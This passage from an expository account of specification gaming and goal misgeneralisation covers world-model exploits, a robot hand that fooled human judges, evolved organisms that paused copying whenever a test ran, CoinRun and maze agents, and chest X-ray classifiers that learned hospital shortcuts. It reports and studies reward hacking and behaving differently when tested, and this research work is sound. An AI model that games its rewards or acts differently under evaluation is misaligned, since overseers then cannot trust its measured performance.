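Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, they scored well in the model because the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The usual temperature formula raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 3% chance of firing at each step, that chance falls below one in a trillion at a temperature of 0.10 and rises to about 4.6% at 1.15.

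Extra randomness also disrupts tricks that need the network to respond in one exact way, although too much makes the task too hard to learn. The researchers could not have chosen the best temperature from scores inside the model, because the temperature that scored highest there, 0.10, scored lowest in the real game.

### A robot hand that seemed to hold an object

After CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested letting people judge an agent's behaviour instead of writing a reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues built a system that does this. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, its estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first is

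e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A lead of 1 point therefore means a 73% chance. The agent trains on these predicted rewards while people continue to compare new clips.

OpenAI reported that a robot hand supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

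From a single camera, a hand around a ball and a hand in front of a ball can look almost the same, so more judges would not have solved the problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and such random mistakes tend to average out over hundreds of comparisons. But if every judge makes the same mistake, the network learns it as part of the task. The agent is then trained to look right from the judge's viewpoint, in the second or two that the judge sees. The white lines helped because they gave the judges information they had lacked.

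The timing of people's judgements also matters. In Pong, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The network had received no feedback on behaviour the agents developed later.

Human judgement worked well when the clips showed what people needed to see. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it would have been hard to write a reward by hand.

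### Why one repair often reveals another exploit

Suppose a simulated creature scores 9 for twitching, 7 for falling over and 5 for walking properly. If the designers fix the bug that makes twitching work, the search will select falling over instead. It will select walking only when every exploit it can reach scores less than 5. The designers usually see only the highest-scoring behaviour found so far, so they don't know how many exploits remain.

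William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The highest-scoring solution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next solution broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so a fast mutant could pass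 the test by luck. On his third attempt, Ofria succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

A stronger search can also find exploits in an environment that seemed sound. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack task in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new agent succeeded 40% of the time, but only by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared as random other characters, and the success check counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit.

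Repeated repairs can eventually produce the intended behaviour, as they did for Sims and the GenProg researchers. But several failed attempts to find an exploit are weak evidence that none exists, especially if the next algorithm will search more effectively.

### What a simulator test says about a machine

A simulator test shows how a design behaves under the simulator's version of physics. The results are more reliable for a design that an engineer drew by hand than for one found by a search in the same simulator. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and each one's simulator score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 32 points too high. A simulator that is accurate enough to check one design can therefore be too inaccurate for choosing among thousands.

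Testing on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the design may still depend on where it was tested. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the lab's temperature, and it relied on quirks of that particular chip. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz wave. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds scored. Tests with another chip, in another room or over a longer period would have exposed these weaknesses.

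Simulators are still an easy way to generate candidates for physical tests. Antoine Cully and colleagues used one to evolve many ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the real robot, it tried some of these gaits and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked.

### Unexpected designs that worked

One of the simulated gaits in Cully's collection kept all six feet off the ground. The team had thought this impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues describe many other useful surprises. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, but many spun their way there. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the standard method, coped better with differences between robots and got them stuck in corners less often. Peter Bentley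 evolved several tables after professional designers said it could not be done, and one of them has been in use for nearly two decades. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that commentators at first suspected was an operator's mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since learned from it.

Researchers can't always tell at first whether a surprising result is an exploit or a good idea. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for routing signals that seemed too short to work. Hodjat's team suspected a bug in the scoring, but when they tested every possible input, the rules gave the right answer each time. Another case is less clear. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of food, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many.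 One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. Lehman and colleagues class this as a solution that exceeded expectations, but on a longer trail it would presumably stop too soon.

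## A game agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin

The organism that counted its steps relied on a trail whose length never changed. An agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, had a similar problem, although its reward had no loophole. The player starts at the left of each level and gets past monsters and other obstacles to pick up a coin, which is always at the far right. Only the coin gives any reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen, using a program that can generate an unlimited number of levels.

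Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels until it reached the coin reliably. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards did not distinguish between them, however varied the levels were.

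The agent's network had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. If it had been steering by the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as going to the coin's old location, but "run right" fits the wall test better.

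### Reading a score of 59%

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This score alone doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin and often failing, because a player that ignores the coin will still collect it when it lies on the way to the right-hand end. We can't tell much from the score until we know how often such a player would get the coin.

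Armstrong and colleagues wrote a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, closing about 8% of the 44.5-point gap between the random program and a perfect score.

The 3.63-point difference is too large to be luck, since chance would typically shift it by only about 0.3 points over 50,000 levels. The most likely explanation, which Armstrong and colleagues also suggest, is that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it covered more ground and ran into more coins. In one level they watched, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

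A better baseline would be an agent that ignores the coin but plays the game equally well. To get one, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and tested the same agent again. Its average reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that their agent missed the visible coin less often than that estimate implied, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

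Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy, a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent recorded images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. From these, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one picture for each, which supplied information that 100,000 training levels had not. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that averaged the two candidates, without a person's help, got it in 65.42%. The comparison with the standard agent is uneven, because only the ACE agents had practised in levels with moved coins.

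### A definition

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a changed environment earns little of R because it still acts capably but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward, R′. Armstrong and colleagues write this more compactly. Let E be the training levels, E′ the test levels, π the agent's policy, and π^R a policy that maximises R. Then

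in E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ ≉ π^R.

In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end.

According to Langosco and colleagues, this can happen only if training is varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations, and if some R′ correlates with R in training but diverges from it in the test. An agent trained on a single level could memorise a series of moves and would fail elsewhere. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn R′. That depends on whether R or R′ is easier for the algorithm to learn, and R′ is often easier because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

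Langosco and colleagues make "acts capably" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no goal. On artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Shah and colleagues add a requirement that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. Without this, a system that had lost the necessary skill might count as having the wrong goal.

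The definition also doesn't specify how little reward counts as "low". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing an agent's result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the CoinRun agent is disappointing but harmless, because nobody would get the coin without an agent either. The agent that followed a misleading bot from sphere to sphere did worse than no agent.

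### Corners, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in mazes. In one, the agent was a mouse and the reward was cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions reduced the problem, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

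One of these agents had learned something about the cheese as well as the corner, and the maze's layout affected which one guided it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this agent, which was trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The researchers also found eleven groups of values inside the network that tracked the cheese, and they could often redirect the agent by changing one value out of 32,768.

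In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. They interpreted this as the agent generalising by colour rather than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to examine this result. They noticed that when the game shrank its images for the agent, lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still chose the gem. Their explanation depends on how computers store colour, which is in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green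 channel can also detect a yellow gem there, but a pure red line doesn't stand out in that channel. The channel an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of training levels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Channel choice explained only part of the variation between agents, but it showed that "prefers colour to shape" was partly a human interpretation of the behaviour.

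The third task had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward, while keys gave none. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth picking up. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

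### How many moved coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher proportions helped more. Shah and colleagues found that when they scattered the training coins over only the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere.

A small share of such levels isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies why in three small grid worlds. If cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce the corner mouse, which scores 0 if the cheese is never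 in the corner after deployment.

The remedy uses regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. The corner mouse has a regret of 0 on most levels and 1 on the rare ones, so its average regret is only 0.01 but its maximum is 1. Ordinary training in effect reduces the average, whereas minimax-regret training reduces the maximum. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent for practice. If the mouse ignores cheese that has been moved, the adversary supplies more levels of that kind.

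Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training an agent to minimise its maximum regret works if the training is good enough. Regret is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. When the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. An agent within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and the same bound holds for any mixture of levels it might meet later.

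The adversary keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, and a more advanced version also makes random edits to them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training succeeded only if about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, but every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most advanced version worked in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. However, it relied on a separate program that solved each level exactly to find the best possible return, and such a program is rarely available outside small grids.

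Without that help, the adversary had to use the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. This worked badly in the researchers' version of keys and chests, where the more advanced adversary did worse than standard training. Levels with many keys had few chests, so the agent seldom did well on them by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the return possible on these levels and dropped them, although they were the ones the agent most needed.

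The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels, and the regrowing shields in StarCraft show how a reward can fail there. The method can only use levels that designers can build or simulate. If no unusual level appears in training and random edits can't create one, the adversary can't find one.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Most of these experiments trained an agent on one task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Twelve agents learned only one goal, and the other 96 later learned a second. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met as a goal.

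Training did not require the agents to choose sensibly between two objects, but their choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs.

Agents kept goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still tended to go for blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first could also stop the agent from learning the second properly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to favour red even more strongly, but it favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Heading for red things already earned the reward, which may be why the agent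 learned little about crosses.

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone, using a model with 57 adjustable numbers. For this they added agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. In 88% of pairs, the model correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This fell to 79% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were left out. A model given only the last goal did clearly worse, but one that left out the order of the goals did almost as well. Order mattered for some pairs of goals but explained little of the overall variation.

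These agents generally followed shape more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's gem result, which is another reason not to treat either preference as a general rule. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's choice, so some of the apparent effect of training history could be chance, although patterns averaged over many agents are less affected.

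### The objection that nobody specified the goal

Someone could object that the CoinRun agent made no mistake. Running right was correct in all 100,000 of its training levels, and nobody told it that the coin was the goal. On this view, the researchers changed the task and then blamed the agent for continuing to do the old one.

Shah and colleagues accept part of this. They say that the feedback in such cases is correct but underspecified, meaning that it fits more than one goal. One of their examples is a program that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. Alice dislikes high prices and night flights, but above all she dislikes stops. She has chosen a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a night flight with one stop at 4 and a day flight with one stop at 8. Her true preferences give each flight a score of

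−1 × price − 5 × stops − 3 if it flies at night,

which makes the three flights worth −10, −12 and −13. But the program might instead learn

+1 × price − 5 × stops + 2 if it flies at night,

which gives 9, 1 and 3. Both formulas pick the flight Alice chose. Suppose she is later offered two non-stop flights, one by day at 3 and one by night at 9. The program will book the expensive night flight. Alice's record contained no false information, and the program fitted it perfectly, but she still has the wrong ticket.

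The objection is strongest for the yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues had no reason to prefer lines to yellow things, and they call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant lines. The objection is weaker for keys and chests, where the agent had collected many keys without ever being rewarded for one. It fails for the mouse that saw moved cheese in 1% of its training levels, because those levels distinguished the cheese from the corner and standard training still produced an agent that went to the corner.

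We can call the result an error without blaming the agent, because the designers knew what they wanted, their reward expressed it correctly, and the trained agent did something else. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, it also scored poorly on the reward it was trained with.

It is also unclear whether any of this matters outside toy games. Shah and colleagues admit that they and others designed many of the examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that many of them depend on very simple systems and that the problem shrinks as training becomes broader, pointing out that a language model can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. The 2% result supports the point about breadth, but a model that can explain a game may not play it well. Shah and colleagues also describe a failure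 in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked sums, each including questions to find the values of two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, the model produced a question about the value of 6. Despite its broad training, it had copied an accidental feature of the ten examples, although the consequences were trivial.

### Choosing tests

Testing the CoinRun agent on held-out levels from the same generator would not have revealed that it had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends testing on held-out proxies as well as held-out examples, where a proxy includes both the measure and the data it uses. For CoinRun, that could mean keeping the reward but changing the rule that places the coin.

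Designers can start by listing what never changed in training, such as the coin's position, the number of keys per chest, or the colour of the goal. They can then change one item at a time and watch where the agent goes. Shah and colleagues suggest doing this systematically, to estimate what fraction of these fixed features cause trouble when they vary. But the list has no natural end, and people tend to overlook whatever has always been the same. Few people, for example, would have listed the colour channels in the gem experiment.

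The test should also record what the agent does, not just its score. An agent that dies halfway and one that runs past the coin to the end both score zero, but the first needs more training, while the second needs training on different levels. The tester should run the same agent with the coin invisible to find out how much of the score comes from reaching the coin by accident.

Finally, designers need to test the copy they will deploy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. One agent navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents appear once in 512 runs, someone who trains and examines 20 copies has about a 4% chance of seeing one. Passing results from those copies would also be weak evidence about the next one, so designers need to repeat the tests whenever they retrain.

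## An X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

Langosco's team could test a game agent by moving a coin. The nearest equivalent for a medical model is external validation, which means testing it on data from places or times not used to build it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The team knew of no earlier study that had checked whether such networks work on X-rays from elsewhere.

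The study used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Indiana's patients were all outpatients.

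The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each on patients it had not met in training, and used the Indiana images only for testing. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
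| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. Pooling the two groups of patients raised the score to 0.931 without changing any of the network's predictions.

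### How knowing the hospital raises the score

Suppose two hospitals each test 100 patients. Hospital A has 40 patients with pneumonia and Hospital B has 10. A program that ignores the lungs gives every patient at A a score of 1 and every patient at B a score of 0. To compute the AUROC, we compare each ill patient with each well patient. The program gets a point if the ill patient has the higher score and half a point for a tie.

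| Ill patient from | Well patient from | Pairs | Points per pair | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 40 × 90 = 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 |
| A | A | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | ½ | 1,200 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | ½ | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 60 = 600 | 0 | 0 |
| All | All | 7,500 | | 5,250 |

The AUROC is 5,250 / 7,500 = 0.70. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the program scores 0.5, and it would also score 0.5 at a third hospital. In general, if a is the share of ill patients who come from hospital A and b is the share of well patients who do, knowing the hospital gives an AUROC of

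0.5 + (a − b) / 2.

In the pooled test set of Zech and colleagues, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone should therefore give an AUC of about 0.86, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two shares. The researchers ran this check after outside reviewers had commented on their analysis. The ranking scored 0.861, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

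The published figures also show roughly where the 0.931 came from. In about 74% of the pairs, the ill patient was from Mount Sinai and the well one from NIH. The jointly trained network must have ranked about 98% of these pairs correctly to reach 0.931. The network trained only on NIH images, which could not have learned that Mount Sinai had more pneumonia, ranked only about 80% of them correctly.

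Doctors at Mount Sinai need help deciding which of their own patients have pneumonia, and the hospital's identity can't help with that. The hospital is arguably legitimate evidence, since a patient there really was more likely to have pneumonia and doctors take such base rates into account too, but the doctors at Mount Sinai already know where they work.

### Did the network use the hospital?

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95%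 confidence.

Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove such clues. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 portable X-rays. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

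A network that can identify the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test this, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each set. The "hospital alone" column below applies the formula above to each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, familiar hospitals | Network, Indiana |
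|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The rise on familiar hospitals is clearer than the fall in Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced network's score there (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

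### Where the networks transferred

Both single-hospital networks did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals. The NIH network's score fell from 0.750 to 0.725 and the Mount Sinai network's from 0.802 to 0.756, but neither drop was statistically significant. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that 39 cases may have been too few to detect a real decline.

The jointly trained network had the best Indiana score of the three, at 0.815, close to its 0.805 within Mount Sinai. The drop from 0.931 therefore occurred mostly because 0.931 was inflated, not because the network broke down in Indiana. But a hospital that bought the network because of that inflated score would still be disappointed. At a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 cases, the network also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia.

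The researchers had too little information about the patients to work out how else the hospitals differed. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labels, because the labelling program counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The networks' input also left out patients' symptoms and history, which doctors need for a diagnosis. The researchers had not written an analysis plan in advance.

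### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection drawn from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images all came from NIH. This is an extreme version of the imbalance at Mount Sinai, because a network could classify every image correctly by recognising its source.

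The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Valencia images, where the positive and negative cases came from more similar sources. These networks also did well on images from the same sources and poorly on images from elsewhere. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also persisted when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

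To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. They swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds by as much.

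External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so a network could use either as a shortcut there too. They inferred, but did not directly measure, that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

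Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors insert them to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so a network can score well by detecting the drain. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so testing at another hospital would not necessarily reveal the problem. Testers need to score images without drains separately.

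### How often researchers test elsewhere

An early review by a South Korean team found that only 6% of radiology AI studies had used outside data, according to AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a larger review of 535 studies from 2015 to 2019, found that 31% had. About a third of those used public data instead of testing at another institution.

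External validation is still far from routine in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from 2026, reports external validation in 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 used a different public collection, which could be another edition of the one used for training. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, also from 2026, reports external validation in 2 of 61 studies.

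Most models tested on outside data lose some performance, but usually not much. In the 77 studies that *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms. More than 80% did worse on outside data and 24% did substantially worse, as AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reported. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) defines "substantially" here as a drop in AUROC of at least 0.10. These figures exclude the many models that nobody tested elsewhere.

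An average is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform at a particular hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on NIH images. The networks scored between 0.869 and 0.921 on NIH patients, but between 0.484 and 0.538 on patients from Stanford, which is no better than guessing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained a network on NIH images and tested it on Stanford patients, but its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled those images, while the NIH labels came from automatic searches of written reports.

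Label quality may also explain part of the disagreement about Stanford, because Chapagai and colleagues used radiologists' labels there and Rafferty and Rajan used automatic ones. It can't explain the whole disagreement, since networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on Stanford images scored up to 0.848 against the same kind of automatic labels. The two teams also chose different findings and trained their networks differently, so the cause remains unclear.

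They do agree that alarm thresholds transfer badly. A network can rank patients correctly at a new hospital even when all its scores shift up or down, but a fixed threshold will then flag far too many or far too few. At Stanford, the network that Chapagai and colleagues trained still ranked patients for oedema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC of 0.83, but the threshold chosen on NIH images caught only about 1 of the 121 cases. In most of Rafferty and Rajan's outside tests, the networks flagged nearly everyone. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a hospital has to check the threshold separately and reset it using its own patients.

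### Tools for finding shortcuts

Many medical image classifiers come with heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. These are meant to help doctors notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can warn of individual errors by measuring how strongly each one concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the network's own confidence never improved the AUROC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, greater concentration on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. False alarms also usually came from something inside the chest, so their heatmaps looked as plausible as those of correct findings.

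The network's confidence alone was a modest but more useful guide. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of its positive findings, the share of false alarms fell at every site, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

Heatmaps can suggest what to test. DeGrave and colleagues first noticed the left/right markers in heatmaps, then confirmed their effect by swapping them. The swap was necessary because, as *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, heatmaps show where a model attended but can't establish what caused its prediction. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that makes such tests easier by producing realistic altered versions of real X-rays.

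Other tools examine the numbers a network computes from an image before it makes a prediction. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combined more than 20 methods that look for traces of features such as a patient's sex, age or race. On artificial data with no shortcut, three methods raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms. On real chest X-rays, a simple test found traces of patients' sex but missed race, which several other methods flagged. After the researchers excluded the three unreliable methods, only 2 to 5 of the remaining 10 flagged each feature. Even a correct detection shows only that the information is present, as with the network that could identify the hospital. Someone still has to test whether the predictions depend on it.

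Newer and larger models take similar shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a general model that handles text and images to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Their tool listed "wiring" among the concepts the model relied on most. The images that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are there because a doctor already suspected that the patient was ill.

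## Two patient risk models trained on a misleading record

Doctors' decisions affect the outcomes in a patient's record, just as they affect which wires and drains appear in an X-ray. A model can therefore predict those outcomes accurately and still be wrong for the decision it is meant to support. This happened with a group of pneumonia models and with a score that American health systems used to decide which patients to offer extra care. Researchers noticed the problem with the pneumonia models before using them on patients, but the problem with the score was discovered only when it was already in wide use.

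### A rule that asthma lowers risk

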